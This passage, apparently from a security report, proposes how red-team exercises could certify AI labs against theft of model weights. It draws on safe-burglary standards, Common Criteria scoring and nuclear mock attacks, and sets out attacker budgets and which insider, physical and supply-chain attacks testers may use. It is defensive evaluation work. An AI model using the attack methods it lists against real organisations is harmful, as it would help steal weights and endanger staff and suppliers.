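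An older German standard, VDMA 24992, prescribed how to build a security cabinet, including how thick its walls should be, and involved no attacks. A burglar who learned to open one such product could open others in a similar way, and the standard needed regular revisions to remove flaws until it was withdrawn. ESSA notes that no current burglary standard relies entirely on construction rules. RAND's benchmarks are also lists of measures, so this history supports adding attacks to them. ESSA is not a neutral judge of the alternatives, since it represents the European security industry and considers the European safe standard's approach the closest to reality. But it also concedes that the points in that standard are subjective and need rechecking every few years.

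Other gaps come from what the tests leave out. LPS 1175 excludes explosives, vehicles, and climbing over or tunnelling under a fence. It also assumes that the wall around a door is at least as strong as the door. EN 1143-1 forbids picking the lock without damage, and a separate standard covers the lock. These exclusions are reasonable for a product that someone else will install, but they would be much harder to defend for a lab, which is responsible for the door, the wall and the fence.

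### Points for time, skill and knowledge

Evaluators under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, look for any workable attack, without a fixed kit, and then score the effort it would take. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, lists the scores used in the general method. An attack gets 1 point for elapsed time if it takes less than a week and 19 if it takes more than six months. Expertise adds between 0 points for a layman and 8 for several experts. Knowledge of the product adds 0 if it is public and 11 if it is critical, meaning the developer restricts it to very few people. Access, which the method calls the window of opportunity, adds 0 if it is unlimited and 10 if it is difficult. Equipment adds up to 9 points.

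The total puts the attack into one of five categories, and the easiest workable attack determines which of the five levels of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5) a product can pass:

| Points for the easiest attack | Effort the attack needs | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
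| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Suppose evaluators find two ways to extract a secret key from a network device. Both require several experts with ordinary equipment and unlimited access to the device. The experts have to work out the design themselves in the slower attack, but have the developer's most closely guarded design documents in the quicker one.

| Factor | Slow attack | Quick attack |
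|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 (more than six months) | 1 (less than a week) |
| Expertise | 8 (several experts) | 8 (several experts) |
| Knowledge | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) | 0 (unlimited) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 0 (standard) |
| **Total** | **27** | **20** |

If only the slow attack existed, the device could pass AVA_VAN.5. Because of the quick one, it can pass only AVA_VAN.4.

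This method handles inside knowledge differently from the burglary standards. Testers of safes receive the blueprints, and the rating doesn't account for how a burglar would obtain them. Common Criteria evaluators also see confidential designs, but the score for an attack that depends on those designs includes the difficulty of getting them. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, extends this to physical samples. Its guide to computing attack potential has rules for rating attacks that evaluators developed on samples whose secrets they already knew.

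A red-team exercise that starts from an assumed breach could use the same accounting. If testers are given an employee's account and steal the weights, they should report how hard it would be for a real attacker to get such an account. Otherwise the lab may dismiss the result as unrealistic, and its critics may assume that anyone could carry out the attack.

At AVA_VAN.2, a product has to resist only Basic attackers, but FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish certification scheme, asks evaluators to also report remaining weaknesses that attackers in the next category up, Enhanced-Basic, could exploit. Two products can both pass even if only one has a known weakness just above the threshold. A lab's certificate could include the same kind of information, such as an attack that would have worked with a little more time.

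Written procedures make part of an evaluation reproducible. Common Criteria (2022) requires the developer's test plan to be detailed enough for someone else to recreate the set-up and repeat the test, and the plan must refer to the exact product version under evaluation. The scores depend more on judgement, because evaluators have to estimate how long an attack would take and how much expertise it needs. Some product types therefore have their own guidance. For example, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) treats access to samples as a separate factor.

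A pass shows that competent evaluators found no workable attack below the threshold in the version they tested. It can't rule out an attack that nobody thought of. GlobalPlatform also points to three difficulties with internet-connected devices. These devices often receive regular patches, while many smartcards can't be updated. Remote attacks matter more than physical ones for connected devices, and the ratings don't really cover attacks with several parts. All three difficulties apply to an AI lab, where the systems change constantly and an attacker might steal a password, exploit a server and then bribe an employee.

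### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests whole sites against a "design basis threat", a description in its rules of the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to repel. The public version includes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may arrive in several groups, and have automatic weapons, explosives and help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the exact number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret, because real attackers could use them to decide how large a force to bring.

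Since 2005, federal law has required a security evaluation with mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years. The attackers and guards use simulated weapons, and referees decide who has been hit. The plant gets advance notice, partly because it needs a second shift of armed guards to protect the site while the first takes part in the exercise. A lab would have a similar problem, since its security staff must still be able to recognise and stop a real intruder during the test.

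Nuclear plant exercises define a loss in a way that is useful for weight security. Engineers first work out "target sets", the smallest combinations of equipment whose destruction would probably cause serious damage to the reactor core or the spent fuel. The defenders lose if the attackers reach a complete set and simulate destroying it. Climbing the fence or destroying one pump out of several isn't enough. For a lab, the equivalent of a complete set might be an encrypted copy of the weights together with its key.

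The fixed threat and common definition of a loss make the exercises comparable between plants, although terrain, guards and the attackers' tactics still differ. A pass shows that one group of guards, who knew an exercise was coming, stopped attackers of the specified strength, but another shift might not have done so on an ordinary night. Critics have also disputed who should employ the mock attackers, since a team with ties to the industry may have reasons not to win.

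Under the NRC's rules, a nuclear plant also doesn't have to protect itself against an attack by an enemy of the United States, which is the government's responsibility. On RAND's scale, however, a private company must withstand foreign intelligence agencies to reach SL4 or SL5. A direct copy of the nuclear scheme would therefore leave out the levels that are hardest to test.

### One organisation instead of many identical units

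| Scheme | Is the attacker fixed in advance? | Is the test repeated? | Is the object one of many identical units? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safes and barriers | Yes: tools, team size and time | Several attacks for one rating; LPS 1175 certification also involves periodic factory audits | Yes |
| Common Criteria | No: a score sets the limit, and the evaluators choose the attack | The result applies to one version | Usually |
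| Nuclear plants | Yes, but the details are secret | At least every three years | No |

Burglary ratings are strong largely because the rated products are mass-produced. Testers can destroy a door, ask the manufacturer for another and attack a different part of it. Under LPS 1175, they may attack only areas that earlier tests have not weakened, and the manufacturer must supply more samples if no such areas remain. A few attacks then provide evidence about every door of that design, as long as the factory keeps building it the same way. However, EN 1143-1 recommends that a test report state that the results apply only to the sample tested, and that nobody treat the report itself as a certificate.

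An attacker who has broken one smartcard can repeat the attack on identical cards, so the smartcard version of the Common Criteria method scores an attack twice, once for discovering it and once for repeating it on another card. Time counts for more in the second score, according to GlobalPlatform's comparison. More than four months of work gets 6 points if spent discovering the attack and 10 if needed again for each new card. A thief who wants one lab's weights has to succeed only once, so a method that is expensive to discover and works nowhere else may still be worth the money.

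Testers can't start each exercise with a fresh copy of an AI lab. If the first team gets in through a misconfigured server, the lab has to fix it, and the second team then attacks a different system. If the lab leaves the flaw open, a real attacker may use it. Employees also remember the first exercise and may be more suspicious during the next one, so the first attack can affect the second even if the lab fixes nothing.

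A lab does contain some identical units. It may run thousands of servers of the same model, with the same locks and tamper-resistant chips. Testing laboratories could test these components to destruction under the existing schemes, so the red team would not have to test them again. But the network that connects them, the list of people with access and the habits of the night shift are specific to each lab.

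Of the three schemes, the nuclear one is therefore the closest model for testing the organisation as a whole. A plant is also a single site that changes over time, so the NRC retests it every three years. That would be a long interval for a lab, which may replace much of its software and build a new data centre in that time. Some financial regulators also test individual organisations, by commissioning attacks on banks' live systems.

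The burglary standards are a better model for describing the attacker, because LPS 1175 lists the permitted tools openly and BRE Global revises the list. The January 2019 revision replaced mains-powered tools in the higher kits with battery and petrol ones, added a second attacker to the three strongest kits and limited the weight of the tools. It also replaced the single-digit rating, from 1 to 8, with a letter and number. The standard includes a table matching old ratings to new ones, so buyers can still interpret older certificates. A specification for lab exercises could likewise define the attackers' budget, skills and software as a dated kit, to be revised when real attackers improve.

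## How much money, time and skill should the attackers have at each level?

RAND's attacker classes are a natural starting point for setting the red team's resources, because each class already has a headcount, a length of time and a maximum budget per operation.

| Class | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and prior access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
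| OC2 | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, outsiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, insider | An employee with far less money and expertise than the outsiders | No figure | No figure | Significant access, for example that of a senior researcher |
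| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

RAND published these definitions in 2024. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research secrets, reprints them unchanged.

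The classes are thresholds on a continuum, so a gang of fifteen with $2 million falls between OC3 and OC4. Each class can also do everything the classes below it can, so if the rules let an OC3 team use an insider, they must let an OC4 team use one too.

### What the budgets would buy

"Several months" is too vague for a contract, so the next table assumes five days for OC1, four weeks for OC2, six months for OC3 and three years for OC5, with 2,080 working hours in a year. It compares RAND's budgets with the cost of labour alone at two hourly rates.

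Both rates come from *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a study in which ten professionals attacked a university's computer network. The lower rate, $60 an hour, is the paper's figure for a professional penetration tester. It matches the average American salary the paper cites for that job, $125,034 a year, so it probably leaves out a consultancy's overheads and profit. The higher rate, $200 an hour, is roughly what the study's participants earned, as each received $2,000 for about ten hours of work.

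| Class | Labour | RAND's budget per person-year | Labour cost at $60 an hour | Labour cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 40 hours | $52,000 | $2,400 | $8,000 |
| OC2 | 160 hours | $130,000 | $9,600 | $32,000 |
| OC3 | 10,400 hours | $200,000 | $624,000 | $2.1 million |
| OC4 | 208,000 hours | $100,000 | $12.5 million | $41.6 million |
| OC5 | 6.2 million hours | $333,000 | $374 million | $1.2 billion |

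The budget per person per year rises from class to class except at OC4, where it is half of OC3's. That figure assumes an OC3 operation lasts six months, but OC3 would have the larger budget per person per year at any length under a year. OC4's budget is too small to pay 100 average American penetration testers, even before buying any tools.

Much of the drop comes from states building tools once and using them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than it would cost someone starting from nothing. RAND gives this elsewhere as a reason not to judge a system's security by what an attack would cost. Its example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that lets an attacker run code on someone else's computer, which might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A gang that had to buy one would spend half of the OC3 budget on it, while an agency that already had one would spend almost nothing.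 Lower wages in many countries may also explain part of the drop, but RAND doesn't say whether its budgets include wages.

A red team with $10 million is much weaker than an OC4 operation with $10 million, because the red team has to buy or build what the agency behind that operation already owns. For OC4 and OC5, the budget alone is a poor measure of how strong the testers need to be.

The totals are plausible. A top nation can run 100 OC4 operations in a year, which would need 10,000 people and $1 billion. RAND reports that the American defence department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and that the head of the FBI implied China has more than 175,000 hackers. A three-year OC5 operation would cost $333 million a year. That is about 40 to 80 percent of what North Korea allegedly spends on all its cyber operations, which fits RAND's description of OC5 as a handful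 of operations by the most capable states.

Ordinary commercial tests involve far less effort than attackers in the upper classes could make. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, according to Lin and colleagues. Two people working for two weeks provide 160 hours of labour, which is as much as an OC2 attacker has but less than 2 percent of what an OC3 attacker has. A lab that cites its annual penetration test as evidence of SL3 is therefore relying on a small fraction of the effort an OC3 gang could make. The elite testers RAND asks for at SL3 would presumably also charge more than either rate in the table.

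At the lowest levels, a small budget no longer implies limited skill. Lin and colleagues also tested ARTEMIS, a program that directs a group of AI agents, on the same network. One version outscored nine of the ten professionals, and its full 16-hour run cost $944, which is within the OC1 budget. It started with the same account as the human testers, and researchers had built and supervised it, so an amateur couldn't have done all of this for $944 at the time. But the researchers have since published the program. If a tester may spend $1,000 on AI agents, the result may no longer represent an attacker with "limited professional expertise". The rules for OC1 and OC2 therefore need to list the AI tools testers may use, and that list needs frequent updates.

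### Fitting a long attack into a short test

A certificate will need more than one trial, and a single full-length OC4 trial would occupy 100 people for a year. Testers therefore have to work for less time than the attackers they represent and get help that makes up for some of the lost time.

At SL3, RAND recommends giving the testers design documents and source code, which save them months of reconnaissance. This makes the testers look too strong, because an attacker who maps a network from the inside produces traffic that the defenders might notice, while reading a diagram produces none. The control team could correct for this by having the testers run the scans they would otherwise have needed, so that the lab's alarms have a chance to go off. The documents can also make the testers look too weak, because a diagram shows the system as its designers planned it, and testers who trust it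 may never look for a forgotten server that isn't on it.

An assumed-breach start credits the testers with getting in. The result is then a conditional probability, and the full chance of theft is:

P(theft) = P(attacker gets the access) × P(theft, given that access)

Suppose testers who start with a researcher's account steal the dummy weights in 20 percent of trials. If an OC3 gang would get such an account in half of its operations and has no other way in, its chance of stealing the weights is 10 percent. The exercise measures only the 20 percent, and the estimate of 50 percent has to come from separate tests or from judgement. The result also depends on which account testers are given, since failing with an intern's account is little evidence of what someone could do with an administrator's.

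In the university experiment, all ten professionals started with a student's account, and each found at least one critical flaw that gave control of a machine. A test that ended at the login page would have missed these flaws. The experiment's main limitation is that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so it doesn't show whether they would have stopped a real intruder.

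State agencies may also know of software flaws that nobody else knows about, called zero-days. Commercial testers rarely look for these. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of people who attack systems for a living, distinguishes searching for known vulnerabilities from hunting for new ones. It concludes that penetration testers would not spend days sending malformed data to a login server in the hope of finding a new flaw. The control team can instead act as referee and give testers the access that a zero-day would provide. The testers name a product, and they receive the access if the referee agrees that the class of attacker they are imitating would know of a flaw in it.

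Granting the testers a flaw to exploit saves them months of research or an expensive purchase, but the attack it allows may be impossible in reality. RAND estimates whether an attack would work from three conditions: the weakness exists in the target, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker will accept the cost and risk. A grant assumes all three. A granted flaw also never crashes a server or leaves traces, as a real break-in might. A strict referee makes the opposite error by refusing to grant flaws that an agency really has.

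The control team should fix the number and type of grants before the exercise starts, so that the referee's decisions during the exercise don't determine the result. For OC3, it could charge each grant to the attackers' budget. At RAND's illustrative price of $500,000 per grant, two grants would use up a gang's whole budget. Pricing grants makes less sense for OC4, because an agency draws on tools it already has. People who know such agencies would have to set the number instead.

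None of this help replaces calendar time. Suppose the defenders have a 2 percent chance of discovering an intruder each week. The intruder then has a 92 percent chance of staying hidden for four weeks, but only a 35 percent chance for a year. If the real attack would take a year because the attacker has to copy the weights out slowly, a four-week test greatly understates the risk of discovery. The control team can use the testers' copying rate to calculate how long the copying would take, but it must also estimate the risk of discovery over that whole period.

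It is also unclear how many hours of labour a given amount of help can replace. Twenty testers working for six months provide 20,800 hours, a tenth of the labour in an OC4 operation. Nobody knows whether design documents, an account and a few granted flaws make up for the other 187,200 hours. Lin and colleagues found some evidence that a little information can help more than a lot of time. They gave a version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that human testers had found but it had missed in its long run, with at most two hours for each level of hint. It found every flaw at least once, though one only with the most detailed hint. They ran each combination of flaw and hint level only once and the attacker was an AI program, so the result doesn't show how many hours a hint would save a human team.

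### Rules for spending, time and stopping

RAND's figures can be tested once they are turned into limits that a control team can enforce. It is easier to limit labour in hours and purchases in dollars than to combine them in one budget, which would leave a highly paid team with less money for tools than an equally strong but lower-paid team. If RAND meant its budgets to include wages, separate limits give the testers slightly too much money, which is the safer error when the lab passes. The numbers below are illustrative.

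| Class | Purchases | Labour and calendar time | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000, including every paid tool | One person, five working days | When the time is up |
| OC2 | $10,000, with the tester's own tools free | One person, four weeks | When the time is up; a tester who is caught may start again with whatever money is left |
| OC3, outsiders | $1 million, including granted flaws, with existing infrastructure free | Ten people, six months | When the time is up; a team that is caught pays to rebuild its infrastructure |
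| OC4 | $10 million, plus a fixed list of free grants | Twenty people, six months, with slow steps projected over a year | When the time is up; the control team replaces infrastructure that the defenders expose |
| OC5 | No limit that represents the class; the team records what it spends | As long as the part under test requires | When the test of that part ends; the result covers only that part |

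In every class, a trial also ends as soon as the testers reach the agreed threshold for a theft. Running out of money doesn't end it, since the testers can keep working with what they have. An OC3 trial by an insider needs its own limits, which depend on the employee's job and access.

Even the smallest budget is worth enforcing, because an OC1 tester could afford five of the $180 USB cables that RAND mentions, each of which can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

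The time limit should include any time the testers spend studying the lab before they attack. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the participant with the highest score did a lot of reconnaissance from outside before receiving the computer provided for the test, and the researchers say this sped up the later work. In a lab exercise, one team could gain the same advantage over another by spending its evenings reading about the lab before the official start.

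The length of each trial also has to be fixed in advance. If the control team can add a week whenever the testers seem close, or end the trial when nothing seems to be happening, its choices will affect the success rate. Ending early is a particular risk because the human participants kept reporting new flaws throughout their allotted time, so they probably hadn't run out of flaws to find. By contrast, one AI agent said it was finished in less than 20 minutes. A team that gives up with most of its time left hasn't made a complete attempt, so its trial shouldn't count as a failed attack.

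### How much testers differ

Two teams with the same budget and hours can produce very different results. For the university experiment, researchers selected ten professionals after reviewing their certifications or published discoveries. All ten attacked the same network of about 8,000 machines, with the same starting account and instructions. Each had four days of access and up to ten hours of active work.

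| Measure | Result for the ten professionals |
|---|---|
| Valid flaws per person | 3 to 13 |
| Different flaws found by the group | 49 |
| Largest share of the 49 that one person found | 27% |
| Total score for difficulty and severity | 25.4 to 111.4 |

Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. If the only route to a lab's weights was a flaw that one tester in ten finds, a single tester would probably miss it, and the lab might look safe. But every participant found at least one critical flaw, so they differed less in whether they could take over a machine than in how many ways they found to do it. These differences between testers therefore matter most when a lab has only one or two weak points.

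The time participants spent typing did not correlate with success. Some started automated scans and came back later for the results, while others searched by hand as the scans ran. The weaker participants relied on automated tools without checking the output. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, testers describe looking for flaws they have exploited before, or for mistakes they used to make as programmers. If testers mostly search for what they already know, people with different backgrounds will find different things, which would explain why the lists overlapped so little.

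Student testers show a similar pattern. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course Around the OWASP Application Security Verification* (2021) describes an exercise in which student teams, working independently, recorded over 450 vulnerabilities, of which 191 remained after removing duplicates and false alarms. This is weaker evidence about elite testers than the university experiment is, but here too, no single team's list would have been a good guide to the software's vulnerabilities.

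Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the university experiment had too few participants for proper statistical tests. It also compared individuals, whereas a team of ten can combine its members' knowledge, so two OC3 teams would probably differ less than two people do. We don't know how much less, which is a reason to measure each team before relying on its results.

### Showing that a team is strong enough

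One way to measure a team's skill is to have it first attack a reference network, meaning a simulated lab that other teams have already attacked. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment that shows how to do this on a large scale. Each of 139 professionals spent a day attacking their own copy of the same simulated network, which had 25 Windows and 25 Linux machines. Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, who designed the experiment, believed it was the largest study of its kind with professional red teamers.

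The organisers kept the conditions as equal as they could. Everyone started with a foothold inside the network and used the same attack computer, with more than 600 security tools. Participants worked alone behind dividers, a supervisor stayed in the room, and the organisers recorded breaks. The analysis excluded a session of ten people because a late start had cut their time, and six others for different reasons, leaving 123.

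That experiment studied decoys and didn't set a standard for testers. For weight theft, the reference network would need dummy weights on a protected server, realistic staff accounts, a limit on outgoing data and defenders who respond to alarms. Without the defenders, it would measure how well a team breaks in but not how well it hides. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues point out that measures of success, such as stealth and speed, can conflict. In Lin and colleagues' data, for example, ranking the professionals by severity alone would put the third-placed one first. The simplest measure for this purpose is whether the team gets the dummy weights out, and how long it takes.

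A good score still doesn't show that a team is as strong as OC3, because no criminal gang will provide a score for comparison. The designers could instead recreate the steps of well-documented criminal attacks in the reference network. A team that can't repeat those attacks is too weak for OC3, although a team that can may still be weaker than the best gang. Far fewer attacks at OC4 and OC5 are public, so only an intelligence agency could say whether a team's score is comparable with its own.

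A reference network could also help estimate how many hours a given kind of help saves attackers. In the decoy experiment, the organisers assigned participants at random to four groups, which differed in whether the network had decoys and whether participants were warned about possible deception. Organisers could similarly choose teams at random to receive the source code or an account. If teams with the code typically needed four weeks to get the weights and teams without it needed twelve, the code would save about eight weeks on that network, though a real lab's code might save more or less.

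The other way to measure a team is to plant flaws and count how many it finds. If a team finds 12 of 20 planted flaws, its estimated detection rate is 60 percent. Suppose it also finds nine flaws that nobody planted. If those were as easy to find as the planted ones, there were about 15 unplanted flaws in total (9 ÷ 0.6), and about six remain. But with only 20 planted flaws, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36 to 81 percent, so the number remaining could be from about two to 16. That range would be wider if it also allowed for luck in how many of the unplanted flaws the team found.

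The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. If the control team plants 20 well-known mistakes, a red team with a good automated scanner may find them all and still miss the unusual flaw that matters. The flaws should be planted in the reference network or in an isolated copy of part of the lab, because a real attacker might be the first to find any planted in the lab's live systems.

The rules for counting flaws need to be public, since one wrong setting on 50 servers could count as one flaw or as 50. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities* (2022) compares its results with an earlier study, in which automated testing found 710 vulnerabilities in one program and 22 in another. The newer study found 23 in a third program. Differences in counting might explain part of such gaps, but the earlier study didn't publish its rules, so the comparison couldn't show whether they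 did.

Both methods measure only skill with computers. An OC4 operation also includes people who recruit informants and get into buildings. A team of excellent hackers may be bad at both, so a red team needs separate evidence of those skills before it can represent OC4 attackers.

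## Which insider, physical and supply-chain attacks may the testers use?

Real attackers bribe employees, threaten their families and tamper with products that thousands of other companies use. Testers can't do any of this, so an exercise needs substitutes, and anyone interpreting its result has to account for what the substitutes leave out.

RAND's list of 38 attack methods, which it calls attack vectors, shows what the exercises have to cover. Most of the awkward ones fall into three of its nine categories: physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. RAND scored the 15 methods in these three categories as follows.

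| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Leaving infected USB sticks or similar devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to work devices elsewhere, such as at home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Opening tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
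| Break-in by armed attackers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seizure of the site by soldiers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Compromised services or equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromised code from outside the lab | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Suppliers with access to the lab's information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bribing or persuading employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a candidate for hire | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
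| Leverage over the lab, for example as an investor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Access that the lab's leaders approve | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The scores run from 1, for up to a 20 percent chance of success, to 5, for more than 80 percent. RAND starts from the rule that a level has to cover any method on which the matching attackers score above 1. By that rule, SL1 has to cover one of these 15 methods, SL2 three, SL3 nine, SL4 fourteen and SL5 all of them.

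RAND scored the methods against an average technology company, but if a method consists of defeating a particular defence, it assumed that the company has that defence. The 3 for opening tamper-resistant hardware at OC5 is therefore an estimate for a target that owns such hardware, while the 5 for bribery is for a company without a serious programme against insiders.

RAND's experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but disagreed widely about physical, supply-chain and human attacks. The published estimates are therefore least reliable for the methods that are hardest to test.

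### Permission comes first

A lab can authorise attacks only on what it controls, and it may control less than it thinks. Iowa's court administration overestimated its control when it hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings and computers. After midnight on 11 September 2019, two Coalfire testers set off an alarm in the Dallas County courthouse, and the sheriff's office arrested them. They went to jail on burglary charges, with bail of $100,000, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020).

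The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019), an official summary of a state senate hearing, describes what had gone wrong. The county sheriff was responsible for the courthouse's security, but nobody had told him about the test. The building also housed offices unrelated to the courts. The contract allowed the testers to pick locks, but court officials had expected them to do so only to reach areas the courts controlled. It also required approval for any test outside 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the officials knew of no request for approval. Coalfire had drafted the contract, and none of the courts' lawyers had reviewed it.

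An outside law firm then investigated and found ambiguous wording and poor supervision but no deception by either side, the Associated Press (2019) reported. The firm couldn't say whether the courts had authority over the parts of a courthouse beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers.

Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) reports that the county attorney dismissed the charges in January 2020 after discussions with the company. The two men had written authorisation from the state's judicial branch when they were arrested. They later settled a lawsuit over the arrest for $600,000, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security*.

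The episode also damaged the courts' security. The same testers had already entered two other buildings unnoticed, including the one that houses the state's supreme court. The chief justice responded to the arrests by barring testers from breaking in or entering outside business hours, the Associated Press reported. The courts therefore lost the most direct way to check whether they had fixed the weaknesses the testers found.

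An AI lab may depend on even more outsiders than the Iowa courts did. Its weights may be in a cloud company's data centre, its offices may belong to a landlord, and its guards may work for a contractor. Each of these outsiders should agree in writing to the exact areas, hours and methods of the test, and lawyers should check that the person who signs has the authority to do so.

Iowa's law-enforcement officials told the senators that officers who respond to an alarm assume a crime is in progress, so someone could get hurt. A senior local police officer should therefore know the dates and have a phone number that the control team answers at any hour. The guards on duty shouldn't know the dates, because they would be expecting intruders, which would spoil the result. If the guards or the police catch the testers, the testers identify themselves at once and the trial counts as a failed attack.

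### Which attacks testers can carry out

RAND doesn't say which of the 38 methods testers may use. The division below is a proposal based on whether everyone whose property or safety is at stake could reasonably agree to an attack, and whether an exercise could reproduce it.

| Category | Testers can carry out | Testers can only simulate | No exercise should attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws, with or without a patch; individual zero-days | A large stock of zero-days | |
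| Compromising credentials | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed passwords; expanding existing access | | |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in its encryption; flaws in its code | Deliberate backdoors; secret material, such as a stolen master key | |
| Bypassing the main defences | Wrong settings; less secure copies; weaker ways to log in | | |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in AI software; prompts that make a model run code; calculating the weights from answers; training an imitation | Tampering with AI software at its source | |
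| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching isolated networks; reading signals that equipment leaks | Wiretaps | |
| Physical access | Direct access; planted devices; defeating locks and cameras; opening protected hardware | Work devices elsewhere | Armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain | | Services and equipment; outside code; suppliers with access to information | |
| Human intelligence | | Bribery; extortion; placed candidates | Leverage over the lab; access that leaders approve |
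| **Number of methods** | **22** | **12** | **4** |

Bribery is in the middle column because a real offer of money would harm the lab even if its own red team made it. An employee who accepted would have agreed to betray the lab, which would then have to dismiss them or keep someone it no longer trusts. Staff who heard about the test might also mistake an attacker's offer for another test. Extortion is worse because a threat harms the person who receives it, whoever makes it. RAND's description of extortion includes the kidnapping of relatives and threats of stabbing.

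Attacks on suppliers could hurt people with no connection to the lab. In 2018 an attacker added malicious code to a component of a widely used software package. Nobody noticed for nearly two months, and RAND reports that the code ended up in 8 million downloads. Testers who put even harmless code into a public package would be experimenting on all its users. Tests in employees' homes and hotel rooms raise a similar problem, because an employee can lend the testers a work laptop but can't consent for a flatmate or a hotel.

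Armed entry is too dangerous to test covertly, because the guards wouldn't know the attack wasn't real. A lab could rehearse it separately, with advance notice, as nuclear plants do.

The other two methods in the last column have a different problem. A lab's leaders commission the exercise, so it can't show whether they would give in to a powerful investor or secretly sell access to the weights.

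### Substitutes for insiders, suppliers and burglars

To simulate bribery or extortion, the control team can recruit a volunteer who keeps their ordinary job and secretly works for the testers. Unlike an attacker who has only a stolen password, the volunteer knows which colleagues check requests carefully and can ask for access without arousing suspicion. The control team should choose the role first, for example a researcher who experiments on the full model, and then look for a volunteer in that role. Otherwise it may recruit someone with a keen interest in security who knows where all the alarms are.

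A volunteer who plays the insider needs a written promise that the lab won't punish them. This makes the simulation less realistic, because someone who risks nothing will probably be bolder than an employee who risks prison. The rules could let volunteers refuse steps that seem too dangerous, but nobody knows exactly where a real insider would stop.

Recruits also don't have to know whom they are helping. RAND explains that an attacker can pretend to be anyone and choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs, or pay the employee to try out a new product. Some trials should therefore use a volunteer who copies files on purpose, and others should use a volunteer who does only what a deceived employee would do, such as install a program.

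A candidate placed by a foreign state is harder to imitate, because the state may have trained that person for years before a lab offered them a job. A tester could join the lab as a new employee, and only the control team would know. This would show what a newcomer can reach in the first few months, but not whether the lab's screening would have rejected a real spy.

Issued credentials cost less than a volunteer and save testers time, and several teams can use the same type of account. They simulate a stolen password better than they simulate a bribed colleague. The control team has to specify what comes with the account. RAND's SL2 measures require a physical security key for sensitive actions, so a username and password alone may give testers very little access. If testers receive a laptop with the key already plugged in, they bypass that defence.

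For supply-chain attacks, a supplier that has agreed to take part can add a harmless component to a product the lab already uses. The component contacts the testers' server and accepts a short list of commands. The supplier signs the update as usual but delivers it only to the lab, and the control team can switch the component off at any time. This tests the lab's checks on incoming software as a real attack would. For public packages, the control team can alter only the lab's private copy.

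At least one trial should start from an obscure supplier, because a test that used only a well-known cloud company would miss routes like the one used against Target, an American retailer. According to RAND, attackers got into Target's network through the heating and ventilation system and stole the financial information of 110 million customers. The supplier trials don't measure how hard it would be to compromise the supplier itself, and a supplier that volunteers may be more careful than the others.

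A referee can also place a device for the testers, such as a small computer connected to the network behind a printer. This is close to ordinary practice. Iowa's court officials described placing a simulated malicious device in a computer as a normal test, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency. Real attackers have also used this method, including thieves who posed as night janitors at a London bank and installed devices that recorded what staff typed.

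RAND's SL3 measures include routine searches for unauthorised devices, so the trial also shows whether these searches work and how long they take. The referee must choose a place that an intruder could have reached. Testers can attack the doors and guards in separate trials.

### How simulated entry affects the result

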